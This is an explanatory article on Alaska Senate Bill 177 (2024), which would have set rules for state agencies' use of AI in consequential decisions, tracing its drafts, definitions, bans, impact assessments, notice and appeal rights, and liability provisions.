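# Alaska Senate Bill 177 (2024): Shelley Hughes's proposed rules for state agencies' use of artificial intelligence

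## What the bill was and which AI systems it covered

Senate Bill 177 (SB 177) would have set rules for Alaska state agencies that use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions about people. Shelley Hughes, then a Republican state senator from Palmer, introduced it on 16 January 2024. One part would have required a disclosure on election messages that contain a deepfake, a realistic but false image or recording of a real person. The other, much longer part would have required agencies to list and assess their AI systems, tell people about them and offer human review, and would have banned some uses. The full Senate never voted on the bill. According to *Beyond the Campaign* (Davis, 2026), Hughes served in the state House from 2012 to 2017 and began a run for governor in July 2025.

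The bill would have regulated state agencies rather than the companies that build AI, and Hughes explained why at the first hearing, on 1 February 2024. In her slides, which appear in the minutes, the Alaska State Legislature's *Senate State Affairs Standing Committee* (2024), she warned that rules for private developers "would stifle innovation and be a fool's errand" in a state with a small population. She focused on agencies because they hold a vast amount of data about residents, Microsoft was about to offer AI tools for state government, and she doubted that Congress would agree on anything soon. Her reasoning is sound up to a point, since a large developer can ignore a small market while an agency has to obey its own legislature. But the bill would have affected vendors too, because agencies buy software from private firms and the bill set security conditions for those contracts.

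### The four versions

The Senate refers a new bill to one or more committees, and each must report it out before it can advance. SB 177's initial referrals were to State Affairs and then Judiciary. A committee can replace a bill with a rewritten version, called a committee substitute. A fiscal note accompanies the bill and gives an executive agency's official estimate of what the bill would cost that agency.

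Drafts carry letters, and the letters don't run in alphabetical order:

- Version B is the original bill, the Alaska State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 177* (2024).
- Version S is the rewrite that State Affairs adopted on 4 April 2024.
- Version H is a further rewrite, which the same committee adopted on 23 April and sent on its way that afternoon.
- Version Y is the printed substitute of 24 April, the Alaska State Legislature's *CS for Senate Bill No. 177(STA)* (2024).

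The committee moved version H, and the Legislature printed version Y. FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site, lists both among the documents for 23 April. Version Y is the published committee substitute, so an agency's lawyer would have had to use its wording to decide whether the agency was a "state agency", whether the decision was "consequential", and whether the software was the kind of AI the bill covered.

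### State agencies

The original bill and the committee substitute define "state agency" the same way. The term covers the University of Alaska, the state's public corporations, and every department, board, commission or other administrative unit of the executive branch. It doesn't cover the courts or the Legislature. On a plain reading, it also doesn't cover city and borough governments, which aren't part of the state's executive branch.

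SB 177 deliberately included the University, so a university hiring office would have had the same duties as a benefits office in Juneau. On 4 April, the day State Affairs adopted version S, it also approved SB 201, a bill on a state office of information technology. The minutes of that meeting, the Alaska State Legislature's *Senate State Affairs Standing Committee* (2024), show that SB 201 left the University and the Alaska Railroad Corporation out of its definition of "state agency".

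### Consequential decisions

Most of the duties applied only when an agency used AI for a "consequential decision". The original bill defined this as any conclusion, decision or judgment by an agency "that can have a legal or significant effect on an individual". Version H replaced that test with a list, according to the minutes of 23 April, the third set titled Alaska State Legislature's *Senate State Affairs Standing Committee* (2024). Under Version H, a decision counted if it could affect a person's legal rights, employment, finances, health or licensure.

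The list is easier to apply. Whether it is narrower depends on the case, and what follows is a reading of the text, since no court or regulator ever had to interpret it. The word "significant" has gone from the test, so a decision that moves someone's finances by ten dollars seems to qualify. Some weighty decisions may drop out, though. Admission to the University of Alaska matters a great deal to an applicant, yet it isn't obviously a matter of legal rights, employment, finances, health or licensure. (A scholarship would be.)

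Hughes reintroduced the proposal in 2025 as Senate Bill 2 (SB 2), with the same definition. Her sponsor statement, *SB 2 Artificial Intelligence Act* (Hughes, 2025), gave hiring, license qualification and eligibility for services as examples of decisions that "impact lives". The first two match words in the definition's list. Eligibility for services is not listed, but it would usually be covered through its effect on finances, health or legal rights. A similar draft discussed by Wyoming legislators in 2026 was more direct, covering decisions on a person's "rights, benefits or obligations provided by law" (Wyoming Public Media, 2026).

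An "individual" is a natural person, so a decision about a company's permit would count only if it also affected a human being in one of the listed ways. A system probably did not have to make the decision by itself to be covered. The original definition of AI included systems that "facilitate human decision making". The rewrite dropped that phrase, but the section on impact assessments still refers to decisions "made or facilitated by the system", which suggests that software advising a caseworker remained covered.

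### From one definition of AI to two

The original bill had a single definition of AI, which covered any automated system that made decisions, or helped people make them, by processing data toward goals that humans had set. The system had to use machine learning, software that handles human language, or "other computational processing techniques of similar or greater complexity".

Spence Purnell, then director of technology policy at the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, thought language like this was too broad. At the February hearing, the committee's chair, Senator Scott Kawasaki, asked whether Adobe Photoshop would fall under the bill's definition of a deepfake. Purnell replied that the example showed the problem with broad definitions. He said Google Search and spellcheck could arguably count as AI, and that the phrase about computational processing techniques needed refining.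 Hughes pointed out that the phrase came from the deepfake definition. The bill's definition of AI used almost the same words, however, so Purnell's concern also applies to the agency rules.

Hughes herself had already proposed limiting the agency rules to generative AI, which she said would improve the bill and cut its estimated cost. She told the committee that rules-based AI is more like an Excel spreadsheet, in which someone enters data and the program calculates a result. Version S limited the rules this way by dividing AI into two categories. In April, Kawasaki asked whether rules-based systems were now exempt from some requirements. Hughes replied that these systems had been in use for some time without significant concerns about harm to individuals, but that the committee could reconsider.

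That is the weakest part of Hughes's case. She offered the committee no evidence for it, and the harm from a bad decision doesn't depend on how the software reached it. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made this objection in an April 2025 statement on SB 2, part of ITIF's *Testimony to the Alaska State Legislature* (2024). He argued that lawmakers should write rules for all automated decisions, because systems that apply fixed rules without meaningful human oversight can also hurt people and leave them little recourse. For example, an eligibility program with one wrong threshold will turn away everyone on the wrong side of it. But an inventory of every program that applies a rule would include much of the software a state owns, which Hughes was trying to avoid.

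### What "generative" meant

The committee substitute defines generative AI much more broadly than the everyday sense of software that produces text, images, audio or video. Its definition closely follows the one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, uses for AI systems of any kind. Member countries approved that revised definition in November 2023, according to an OECD memorandum. The table compares the two definitions.

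| Element | OECD: "AI system" | SB 177: "generative artificial intelligence" |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | "a machine-based system" | "a machine-based system" |
| Aims | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
| What it does | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | "infers how to generate outputs from input the system receives" |
| Kinds of output | predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, as examples | no examples |
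| Effect | outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments" | no such condition |
| Autonomy | systems vary in their level | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| Adaptiveness | systems vary after deployment | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

Alaska's drafters labeled the definition "generative", but nothing in it restricts it to systems that create content. If anything, it is looser than the OECD's, because outputs need not influence any environment. Its phrasing on autonomy and adaptiveness is close to that of the European Union's AI Act, whose definitions Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, had recommended to the committee in February. The Texas Legislature's *C.S.S.B. No. 1964*, a bill on government use of AI, and the Wyoming draft apply the same formula to AI in general, under the term "artificial intelligence system".

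Read literally, the bill's definition of generative AI covers predictive scoring models, even if they produce no text or images. Suppose an agency trains a model on past unemployment claims and uses it to give each new claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. The model is machine-based, has an explicit objective, and infers the score from the details of the claim. The definition sets no minimum for autonomy, which can be at "varying levels", and it makes adaptiveness optional by saying that a system "may exhibit" it.

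The bill's structure also suggests that it covers trained models that don't generate content. The committee substitute recognizes only two kinds of AI, generative and rules-based. If a trained model were neither, it would not count as AI, and the bill's ban on facial recognition would miss most facial recognition, which uses trained models to match faces, not to create anything. Legislators are unlikely to have intended that gap.

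A court that found the bill's definition of generative AI unclear might read it in light of the term's ordinary meaning, which could exclude fraud scores. Hughes described generative AI to the committee as the new, emergent technology, which sounds more like chatbots. Simple models are harder still to classify. An analyst could fit a formula to old claims once, fix its weights and type them into a spreadsheet, which would then only multiply and add. The spreadsheet might be said to "infer" its output, or it might count as rules-based AI, which the bill describes as producing no "inferential output beyond its original programming". The OECD's usage doesn't settle this, because it counts "knowledge-based approaches" as AI alongside machine learning, and those approaches can include systems whose rules a person wrote by hand. The Department of Administration ("the department" in the bill), which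 was to write the regulations, would probably have had to decide how to classify such models.

### Which duties reached which systems

The answer mattered because the drafters added the word "generative" in some places and left it out of others. This is how the duties divide in the committee substitute:

| Provision | What it reached |
|---|---|
| Inventory and impact assessments | Generative AI used for consequential decisions |
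| Notice, consent, appeals and the rule on video job interviews | Generative AI used for consequential decisions |
| The department's regulations on buying and using systems | Generative AI used for consequential decisions |
| Bans on biometric identification, emotion recognition, manipulation and social scoring | Any AI used for consequential decisions |
| Ban on data hosted in foreign-adversary countries | Any AI used for consequential decisions |
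| Security standards for contractors | Any AI used for consequential decisions |
| Lawsuits over gross negligence or misconduct in using AI | Any AI, whatever the use |
| Notice before passing personal data to another agency | Any transfer, with or without AI |

"Any AI" includes rules-based AI, defined as a program or algorithm that processes information "in a logical way" and infers nothing beyond its programming. That definition covers a great deal of ordinary software, including payroll systems and Hughes's own example, a spreadsheet that calculates a benefit. Read literally, the committee substitute would have barred an agency from contracting for payroll software unless the vendor met the federal security controls.

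The original bill may have been narrower on this point. Its definition required techniques at least as complex as machine learning or natural language processing, and a spreadsheet formula is neither. Hughes evidently thought the original already covered rules-based systems, since she blamed them for the size of the fiscal note, and Purnell, who worried about spellcheck, seems to have read it the same way. But the original text did set a complexity threshold, which the substitute removed. The substitute excused simple software from the inventory and the assessments but brought it more clearly under the bans and the contract rule. The summary of changes for version S lists each place where "generative" was added to exclude rules-based AI, but gives no reason for leaving the word out elsewhere.

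The Alaska State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 2* (2025), from the next Legislature, has the same definitions. Purnell, by then at the R Street Institute, another think tank, endorsed the bill, calling it well written, according to the minutes of its hearing, the Alaska State Legislature's *Senate State Affairs Standing Committee* (2025).

### The exemption for the Department of Public Safety

Version S also added an exemption for systems that the Department of Public Safety, which includes the Alaska State Troopers, uses to investigate "criminal offenses, missing persons, or other exigent circumstances". The ordinary rules would still apply if the department used AI for other purposes, such as screening job applicants. The exemption does not cover other state agencies, even if they investigate crimes.

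For an investigative system, the first clause of the exemption lifts five things:

- the impact assessment
- the group of duties on notice, consent, appeals and video interviews
- the ban on biometric identification, including facial recognition
- the duty to notify people before transferring their data to another agency
- the department's regulations on buying and using AI

The troopers could therefore have run facial recognition on a suspect without telling that person and without ever assessing the system.

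Several rules would still have applied to Public Safety's investigative systems. The department would have had to report its generative systems for the inventory, and it could not have used emotion recognition, subliminal manipulation or social scoring for consequential decisions. The security standards for contractors would have remained in force, and people could still have sued over gross negligence or misconduct. On its face, the ban on data hosted in foreign-adversary countries would also have applied, but it depended on a list of countries that was to come from the same regulations from which investigative systems were exempt. The ban could be read as only borrowing that list, and so as still applying, but a lawyer for Public Safety could argue that the exemption covered the ban too.

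For each system, the inventory was to give its name, vendor, a description of its general capabilities and uses, whether the agency had assessed it before putting it into service, and the date of the latest assessment. The second clause of the exemption would have made only the description confidential for investigative systems, both in the published inventory and under the state's public records law. The name and vendor would still have appeared, and for a well-known product, readers could infer most of the description from them.

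This clause also cites the wrong subsection. It refers to the inventory published under section 44.99.700(b), but version H moved publication from (b) to (c) when it inserted a new (b) on removing retired systems from the inventory. The printed substitute still has the old reference. The error would hardly have mattered in practice, since only (c) deals with publication and (c) itself refers to the exemption. SB 2 cites the correct subsection.

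## What agencies would have had to do before and while using a system

### The four bans

An agency considering a new system would first have had to check whether SB 177 banned it. The bill would have barred agencies from using AI for consequential decisions if the system involved biometric identification, emotion recognition, "cognitive behavioral manipulation" or social scoring. The original bill and the committee substitute have the same list and definitions.

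The list resembles the practices that the European Union's AI Act bans. The table compares Alaska's definitions with the descriptions in the European Parliament's public guide, *EU AI Act*. The entry on emotion recognition comes from the Parliament's March 2024 statement, which the Benton Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Act* repeats.

| Practice | SB 177's definition | The EU ban, as the Parliament describes it |
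|---|---|---|
| Biometric identification | Analyzing physical or behavioral characteristics "to uniquely identify the individual"; includes facial recognition | "Biometric identification and categorisation of people", and real-time remote identification such as facial recognition in public spaces |
| Emotion recognition | Analyzing bodily expressions, including facial and verbal ones, to identify or predict emotions | Emotion recognition in workplaces and schools |
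| Cognitive behavioral manipulation | Using a subliminal technique to influence someone's behavior toward a desired outcome | Manipulation "of people or specific vulnerable groups", such as toys that encourage dangerous behavior in children |
| Social scoring | Rating a person's "trustworthiness or social standing" by behavior or by socioeconomic, political or religious status | "classifying people based on behaviour, socio-economic status or personal characteristics" |

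No record shows that Alaska's drafters worked from the EU's text, though "cognitive behavioral manipulation" is an odd enough phrase that borrowing seems plausible. The dates also allow it. EU negotiators reached their deal in December 2023, a month before Hughes introduced SB 177, and the European Parliament's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, already mentioned bans on social scoring and manipulation. Persily recommended the EU Act in February, when the bans were already in the bill. In April Hughes named some of her sources, and the Alaska State Legislature's minutes mention the Reason Foundation, Stanford Law School and the state's own technology department, but no European source.

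Alaska's proposed ban on emotion recognition would have gone further than the EU's by covering benefits interviews as well as job interviews. The EU bans some practices that SB 177's list left out, including predictive policing based solely on profiling. It also limits police more tightly, allowing them to match faces after the event only to prosecute serious crimes and only once a court approves. SB 177's exemption for Public Safety investigations would have required no court approval.

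The definition of social scoring could have caused the most trouble because it doesn't distinguish a citizen score from an ordinary credit check. A model that scores unemployment claims for fraud arguably rates claimants' trustworthiness based on their behavior, which the bill prohibits. An agency could argue that the model scores the claim, not the person. That argument is harder to make for credit scores, which could be a problem for the state's public corporations that lend money.

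The biometric ban has a similar problem. Software that matches fingerprints for a required license check analyzes a physical characteristic to identify someone, and licensure is on the list of consequential decisions. Read literally, the ban might even cover a benefits system whose staff log in with a fingerprint. The committee doesn't seem to have discussed either case. When Kawasaki asked in February whether companies could store biometric identification, Hughes pointed to the bill's login security rule and offered to get more information from the Department of Public Safety, according to the Alaska State Legislature's minutes. The ban covers use and doesn't mention storage.

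### Conditions on buying

If nothing in the system was banned, the agency would have turned to where its data sat and how well the vendor protected it.

The original bill would have barred agencies from using any system that used data hosted in China (including Hong Kong and Macao), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, or Venezuela "under the regime of Nicolás Maduro Moros". Version S replaced this list with "foreign adversaries", which the department would have designated by regulation, "considering determinations made by the United States". A staff summary described these as countries that the US State Department had determined to be adversaries, but the text would only have required the Alaska department to consider federal decisions.

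The minutes record no clear reason for the switch. In February Hughes had mentioned advice from the Legislature's chief information officer about a policy with a "dynamic list", but she did not make clear what was on it. Regulations are easier to update than a statute, which matters for an entry like Venezuela's that depended on one man staying in power. But the change would also have delayed the ban, which would originally have applied to six countries from the day the law took effect. Under the rewrite, no country would have been covered until the department finished its regulations, and the bill set no deadline for those. The department's cost estimate, *Fiscal Note* (Smith, 2024), listed their date as "TBD". By April 2025 Hughes wanted to change the rule again. She suggested that SB 2 refer to the US Code for its list, because views on which nations are hostile may differ, according to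 the minutes (Alaska State Legislature, 2025).

In every version of the bill, the test depended on where the data was kept, regardless of who owned the company. An American firm that hosted data in Hong Kong would have failed under the original list, even though a Chinese firm that kept all its data on servers in Oregon would have passed.

The security condition changed more. At first, a vendor needed only multi-factor authentication, which makes users prove their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a code sent to a phone. Version S replaced this requirement with the security and privacy controls in Special Publication 800-53, Revision 5, from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. The department could adopt later editions by regulation.

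That publication is a catalog of safeguards for information systems. Revision 5, from September 2020, has more than a thousand controls and enhancements in 20 families. They cover, for example, who can see which data, how an organization logs and reviews activity, how it screens staff and checks its suppliers, what it does after a break-in, and how it handles personal information. A vendor can often turn on multi-factor authentication, a small part of one family, in a few days, but to meet the catalog it would need written policies, people to carry them out, and continuous monitoring.

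SB 177 left unclear how much of the catalog a vendor had to implement. NIST expects organizations to select controls that suit the risk, and a companion publication, 800-53B, provides starting sets for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. The bill didn't specify which set applied or who would check the vendor's work. A vendor couldn't have told from the bill whether it qualified, though the department could have settled this by regulation.

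ITIF objected to this kind of rule in its 2025 testimony, arguing that data protection should cover every system that handles sensitive data, whether or not it uses AI. It argued that stricter rules for AI would lead agencies with little money to choose systems without AI, even if they work less well. The objection is weaker against the committee substitute than it first seems, because the security rule also covered rules-based AI. The bigger gap was that the rule applied only to contracts, so an agency that built its own system could have ignored it.

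### The impact assessment

The head of an agency that used generative AI for consequential decisions would have had to assess the system at least every two years. The original bill and the committee substitute list the same eight subjects:

1. how effective the system is
2. what human oversight it has
3. what mechanisms hold someone accountable for it
4. how a person can appeal a decision that it made or helped to make
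5. its benefits, liability and risks for the state, including cybersecurity and intellectual property, and any steps to reduce them
6. its effects on people's liberty, finances, livelihood and privacy, including effects from location data
7. any unlawful discrimination or unlawful disparate impact, which is when a rule that looks neutral falls harder on one group
8. the policies and procedures for using it in consequential decisions

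On its own, the two-year assessment cycle would have let an agency run a new system for most of two years before assessing it. The department's regulations were to require an assessment before first use, but until those regulations existed, the statute itself would not have required one.

The eight subjects are well chosen, and honest answers would tell an official most of what they needed to know. But the bill set no minimum standard for the answers, including on accuracy, and required no outside reviewer, so the agency that chose a system would also have assessed it. The committee substitute required the agency head to send the assessment to the department and consult the commissioner of administration "to determine future use of the system". It didn't specify who would prevail if the two disagreed, or require the agency to reject or stop using a system after a bad result.

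Connecticut had already passed a law with a narrower assessment but a stricter consequence for failing it. Public Act 23-16, *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence, Automated Decision-Making and Personal Data Privacy* (2023), requires an agency to assess an AI system for unlawful discrimination and disparate impact before implementing it. The agency can't implement the system if the agency head determines that it will cause either. A separate body, the Department of Administrative Services, keeps assessing systems in use. Alaska's regulations were also supposed to "ensure" that systems didn't discriminate unlawfully, but the bill left the method to Alaska's department.

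There is stronger evidence that SB 177 borrowed from Connecticut than from the EU. Hughes told the committee on 23 April 2024 that she had worked on the issue with James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator. She didn't say which parts came from Connecticut, but the wording is very close. Connecticut's act calls for policies on the "development, procurement, implementation, utilization and ongoing assessment" of AI systems, and SB 177 calls for regulations on the same five things in the same order, with "use" in place of "utilization". Both also contain the phrase "conclusion, decision or judgment", apart from a difference of a comma.

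Connecticut gave its officials until 1 February 2024 to write their policies. Alaska's drafters copied much of the task and left out the deadline.

### The public inventory

Every two years the department would have listed the generative systems that agencies used for consequential decisions and published the list on its website. Smith's estimate assumed that the department would buy software to track them. Version H also required the list to include the date of each system's latest assessment, and required the department to remove systems from the list if agencies no longer used them.

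Connecticut's inventory is broader than Alaska's would have been and comes out more often. It is published every year and covers every AI system a state agency uses, with a field for whether the system made, informed or materially supported a decision. Connecticut's courts have to publish one as well. The Connecticut Department of Administrative Services also plans to update the agencies' list as new systems arrive. That list, the State of Connecticut's *Executive Branch Artificial Intelligence System Inventory*, is an open dataset with changes as recent as December 2024. Alaska's narrower scope would have spared officials from cataloging every transcription tool, but an agency could have kept a system off the list by deciding that the system's decisions weren't consequential.

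Here is what an entry might have looked like. The system and the vendor are hypothetical.

| Field | Hypothetical entry | What a reader still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Name | ClaimSort | Which agency uses it |
| Vendor | Example Analytics, Inc. | The price, or the terms of the contract |
| General capabilities and uses | Scores new unemployment claims for possible fraud; staff review high scores | How often it is wrong, what data it uses, how many people it flags |
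| Assessed before first use? | No | Why not |
| Latest assessment | 14 March 2026 | What the assessment found |

Surprisingly, the required fields did not include the agency's name. They were a minimum, so the department could have added it, and a good description would often identify the agency anyway. The two assessment fields would have let anyone see that the agency launched ClaimSort without an assessment, and work out in March 2028 that the next one was due. A reader would have needed the assessment itself to learn its findings.

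### The end of web publication

The original bill would have required the department to publish every assessment on its website. Hughes presented this in February as one of the bill's transparency measures, and her slide included the phrase "algorithmic assessment made public". Version H removed the requirement less than three months later.

According to the Alaska State Legislature's minutes of 23 April, Hughes said that industry had asked for the change, that companies which had welcomed the bill's approach had begun to push back, and that publishing the assessments could damage a developer or vendor. The minutes don't name any company. The concern has some basis, since the assessments were to cover cybersecurity risks and intellectual property, and a full account of a system's weaknesses would help an attacker. That is a reason to redact some passages or publish a summary, but Version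 H also kept the findings on accuracy and discrimination off the website, and an applicant would most want to read those.

Removal from the inventory would have been a weak warning to the public, though Hughes argued that it would tell people there had been a problem with a tool. Agencies also drop software when a contract ends or something cheaper comes along, and the bill required removal in those cases too, with no reason given. The bill didn't require the department to keep old inventories online or list what it had removed, so only someone who had saved an earlier copy would notice the change. And if an agency found that a system was biased but kept using it while the vendor worked on a fix, the entry would stay in place, and the public would get no warning from the inventory while the system was still making decisions about them.

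Residents could probably have requested the assessments. Alaska's Public Records Act generally opens state agencies' records to anyone who asks, with exceptions, and version H didn't make the assessments confidential. It exempted only the descriptions of Public Safety's investigative systems from records requests, so a court would likely have inferred that the usual rules applied to the rest.

Those rules leave an agency some room to refuse a request. It could invoke an exception for security details or a vendor's trade secrets. Alaska's courts also let officials withhold some documents they write while making a decision. An agency might have argued that this covered the assessment, since version H had just turned it into a document for deciding a system's future. It is uncertain whether that argument would have worked, especially once the decision was made. Even a successful request takes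 time, and a person who has just lost a benefit may have only weeks to appeal.

Hughes kept the change when she reintroduced the proposal as SB 2, under which assessments go to the department but don't have to be published. Her office's documents from February 2025 described the bill differently. In her sponsor statement, Hughes promised a "public report" of benefits, liabilities and risks, and the Alaska State Legislature's *SB 2 An Act Relating to Artificial Intelligence Sectional Analysis* (2025), which explains the bill clause by clause, says the bill "requires the publication of impact assessments". That was true of the original SB 177, and her staff may have reused an old summary. By the April hearing, the slide on assessments no longer mentioned publication.

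## What residents could have demanded

A hypothetical nurse, Ruth, moves from Oregon to Anchorage and applies for an Alaska nursing license. The licensing board runs each application through software that compares it with past ones and recommends approval, denial or a closer look. A staff member then decides. The bill's definitions would have covered the board, the licensing decision and the software. Under the committee substitute, the board would have had to give Ruth notice, a say over some of her data, and an appeal to a human being.

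### Notice

The Alaska State Legislature's printed substitute required an agency to notify "each individual who may be legally or significantly affected" by its use of a system. The words "each individual" suggest that a general statement on the agency's website would not have been enough, though a sentence on the application form probably would have been.

The clause set no deadline, so the board could have told Ruth about the software when she applied or when rejecting her. Early notice would have been much more useful, because if Ruth knew that software would read her file, she could attach a letter explaining a two-year gap in her work history before the gap counted against her. The clause also didn't specify what the notice had to include, so the board wouldn't have had to name the software, reveal what it recommended, or tell Ruth which facts it relied on. The department could have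 settled all this by regulation, but it wasn't required to.

Version H also made the bill inconsistent by removing the test of a legal or significant effect from the definition of a consequential decision but keeping it in the notice and appeal clauses. Ruth's case would have met both the definition and the test. But a decision that cost someone ten dollars could have brought a system under the bill without entitling that person to notice, since ten dollars is hardly significant.

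### Consent for sensitive data

The board would have needed Ruth's consent before "soliciting or acquiring" sensitive personal data for the software to use. Version S extended this to data "from or about" the individual, which made clear that the rule covered Ruth's own answers as well as records that the board got elsewhere. The final list of sensitive data had six entries:

- data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, or religious or philosophical beliefs
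- genetic data
- biometric data, when used for biometric identification
- geolocation data
- bank account information or financial records
- Social Security numbers and other personal identifiers from a government or institution

The bill's original text had only the first four. The last two were added in April and would have made the rule apply far more often. A licensing board has little reason to ask a nurse about her politics or her DNA, but it may well want her Social Security number and the number of her Oregon license, which is also a government identifier. The board could have avoided asking for consent by removing those numbers before the software read the file, because the rule covered only data that the system would use. That would have been a good outcome, since the software doesn't need a Social Security number to assess a nurse's qualifications.

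The list omits health records and criminal history, which may be the most sensitive part of a nurse's file. Under SB 177, the board could have entered an old conviction or a record of addiction treatment into the software without asking Ruth first, though other privacy laws might have prevented this.

The entry on biometric data would have had very little effect. Under the ban on biometric identification, the board's software could not lawfully have matched Ruth's fingerprints, even with her consent. Neither the ban nor the consent rule applied to Public Safety's investigative systems. The entry might have mattered if one system had identified a person by fingerprint and a second system had used the same data for something else.

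The largest gap is that the bill didn't specify what the board should do if Ruth refused consent. The board could have sent her file to a human reviewer, which would have been sensible, or treated her application as incomplete. Only the state can issue an Alaska nursing license, so consent would have meant little if refusing it ended the application. Ruth could have withheld certain data from the software, but she would have had no right to stop the board from using it to screen the rest of her file.

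### The appeal

An agency would have had to provide "an appeals process that includes manual human review" for anyone legally or significantly affected by its use of the system. This would have covered Ruth even though a staff member made the decision, because the software's recommendation could have affected the result. She could have appealed without proving that the software had made a mistake.

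The one-line clause omits most of what makes an appeal useful. It set no time limit, so a review could have taken a year while Ruth went without work as a nurse. It didn't require the agency to give reasons for the first decision or for the result of the appeal, and an applicant who doesn't know why she lost can only guess what to argue. The reviewer could have been the same person who followed the software's advice the first time. "Manual human review" is also undefined, so an agency might have claimed that a glance at the software's score qualified just as a fresh reading of the whole file would.

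Ruth might have had hearing rights under other Alaska law, and the bill left unclear how the new appeal would fit with them. The board would at least have had to describe its appeals process in writing as part of the impact assessment.

### Video interviews for state jobs

The bill would also have protected people applying for jobs at state agencies. An agency, such as a state hospital, would have had to tell applicants about any video interview that involved generative AI and get their consent before using the AI.

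This consent was stronger than the one for sensitive data, because it covered the use of AI itself. As a job applicant, Ruth could have refused to let software score her recorded answers, a right she didn't have when software scored her license file. But the rule applied only to video. If the hospital had used AI to rank résumés or assess a telephone interview, she could not have refused, though she would still have had the general rights to notice and appeal. Here, too, the text didn't protect an applicant from losing the job for declining.

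The ban on emotion recognition would probably have prevented the hospital from using software that judges a candidate's enthusiasm from her face or voice, even if she consented.

### Data passing between agencies

The original bill barred a state agency from giving another agency data about a person without that person's consent, unless a law required the transfer. The rule covered any such data, whether or not either agency used AI.

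At the first hearing, Hughes said the section would need refining, according to the Alaska State Legislature's minutes. The Legislature's chief information officer had told her that numerous departments shared 42 applications on myAlaska, the state's website for online services. Hughes also said that agencies wouldn't need consent to share data with the Department of Public Safety or the courts. She was right about the courts, which the bill didn't count as a state agency. But Public Safety is a state agency, and the original text didn't exempt it.

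Version S replaced the consent requirement with a notice requirement and exempted Public Safety's investigative systems. If the nursing board had wanted Ruth's employment records from the labor department, the department would have had to notify her, but she could no longer have stopped the transfer. The clause didn't specify what the notice had to contain. A standard warning on a form that the state may share the applicant's data might have satisfied it, even though people tend not to read such warnings.

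The next Legislature passed a data-sharing law that does not require notice to individuals. *Senate Bill No. 181* (2025) allows the Department of Labor and Workforce Development to share information it collects through unemployment insurance with other state agencies, including the University of Alaska, for a statewide statistics program, program evaluation, educational outreach or policy research. Federal confidentiality rules must permit the disclosure, and the receiving agency must sign a written agreement. Earlier law allowed such sharing only for the statistics program.

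Senate Bill 181 came from a legislative task force on the seafood industry. In the Alaska State Legislature's *Senate Bill 181 "Improving Alaska's Inter-Agency Data Sharing" Sponsor Statement* (2025), the task force complained that restrictive statutes were creating "silos" that slowed permits and hid workforce trends. FastDemocracy's *An Act relating to disclosure of information* records votes of 17–0 in the Senate and 40–0 in the House. The bill became law without the governor's signature on 30 June 2026 and took effect on 4 October. The Alaska Senate Majority's *Majority Accomplishments* (2026) describes the shared data as "disaggregated", meaning that agencies can share detailed records as well as totals.

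SB 181 partly takes the opposite approach to SB 177. It relies on contracts between agencies to protect people's data, while Hughes's bill would have involved the people themselves. But SB 181's purposes are statistics, evaluation, outreach and research. It doesn't authorize a licensing board to look up Ruth's wages to judge her application, a use closer to SB 177's subject.

The two bills would have conflicted in practice. SB 177's exception for transfers "required by law" would not have covered transfers under SB 181, which permits them but doesn't require them. The labor department would have had to notify every worker in a research file before sending it to the University. Hughes's transfer rule needed an exception for research. Notifying one nurse costs little, but notifying a whole workforce about a statistical study costs a lot and protects people very little.

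### The right to sue

Purnell told the committee in February that the civil liability section was an essential part of the bill. He had a point, because SB 177 set no fines for agencies that ignored its rules, so the threat of a lawsuit would have been the main deterrent.

A person could have sued a state agency in superior court for harm caused by a violation of the bill or its regulations, or by gross negligence or reckless or intentional misconduct in an agency's use of AI. Suppose the board's software misread Ruth's Oregon record, the board denied her a license and then refused her a human review, and she lost $40,000 in wages before it corrected the mistake. She would have had to prove that breaking the appeal rule caused her loss, but not that anyone was careless. Suing over a missing notice would have been much harder, because Ruth would have had to show that receiving it would have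 led to a better outcome for her.

Under the agency rules, residents could have sought money, but the rules did not provide for a court to order a faulty system switched off. The bill's election rules did allow a court to order someone to stop spreading a deepfake.

Suing the state is harder under existing law. The Alaska State Legislature's *Title 9. Code of Civil Procedure* lets people bring contract claims and tort claims (those over civil wrongs such as negligence) against the state. But it bars tort claims over an employee's careful execution of a statute, and over "discretionary" functions, even if an official abused that discretion. The Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm, notes that Alaska's courts read the second exception fairly narrowly, protecting basic policy choices but not day-to-day operations. SB 177 would have let Ruth sue directly over a broken duty, avoiding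 much of this argument. However, it didn't amend the exceptions, so the state could still have invoked them. That defense looks weak for duties the bill imposed with the word "shall", but stronger against a claim that the board was grossly negligent in choosing its software, since that choice might count as policy.

#### Removing employees as defendants

The original bill allowed suits against "the state or state employee". Alaska law normally protects state employees from suits over acts within the scope of their jobs and makes the state the defendant, unless another state law expressly authorizes a suit against an employee. The original SB 177 would have authorized such suits, so a clerk who forgot to send Ruth her notice could have been sued personally.

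Version H removed employees from the section, according to the Alaska State Legislature's minutes of 23 April. It also added that the section authorized no claim against anyone except a state agency, so Ruth couldn't have used it to sue the software's vendor either. Employees guilty of gross negligence or malice could still have been sued under existing law, because their usual immunity doesn't cover that conduct.

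#### Punitive damages

SB 177 allowed punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Alaska law requires judgments against the state to be "without punitive damages". The state's supreme court has also applied that rule to the University of Alaska, according to Midpage's *University of Alaska v. Hendrickson*.

The court has also been reluctant to find exceptions. In 1997 it threw out a $160,000 punitive award to Glenda Greenfield, a former acting director of nursing at a state psychiatric hospital, who had sued under Alaska's Whistleblower Act. The act mentions punitive damages and allows suits against the state, but it also allows suits against individuals, and the court held in *State of Alaska v. Glenda J. Greenfield* (FindLaw) that it didn't "expressly and specifically" authorize punitive awards against government.

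The original SB 177 had the same weakness, since a court could have applied its punitive damages clause to employees alone. Version H removed employees, which probably strengthened the case for punitive damages against the state. With agencies as the only possible defendants, the clause would have no effect unless it applied to them. A court might still have refused to award punitive damages because the drafters left the general prohibition in place.

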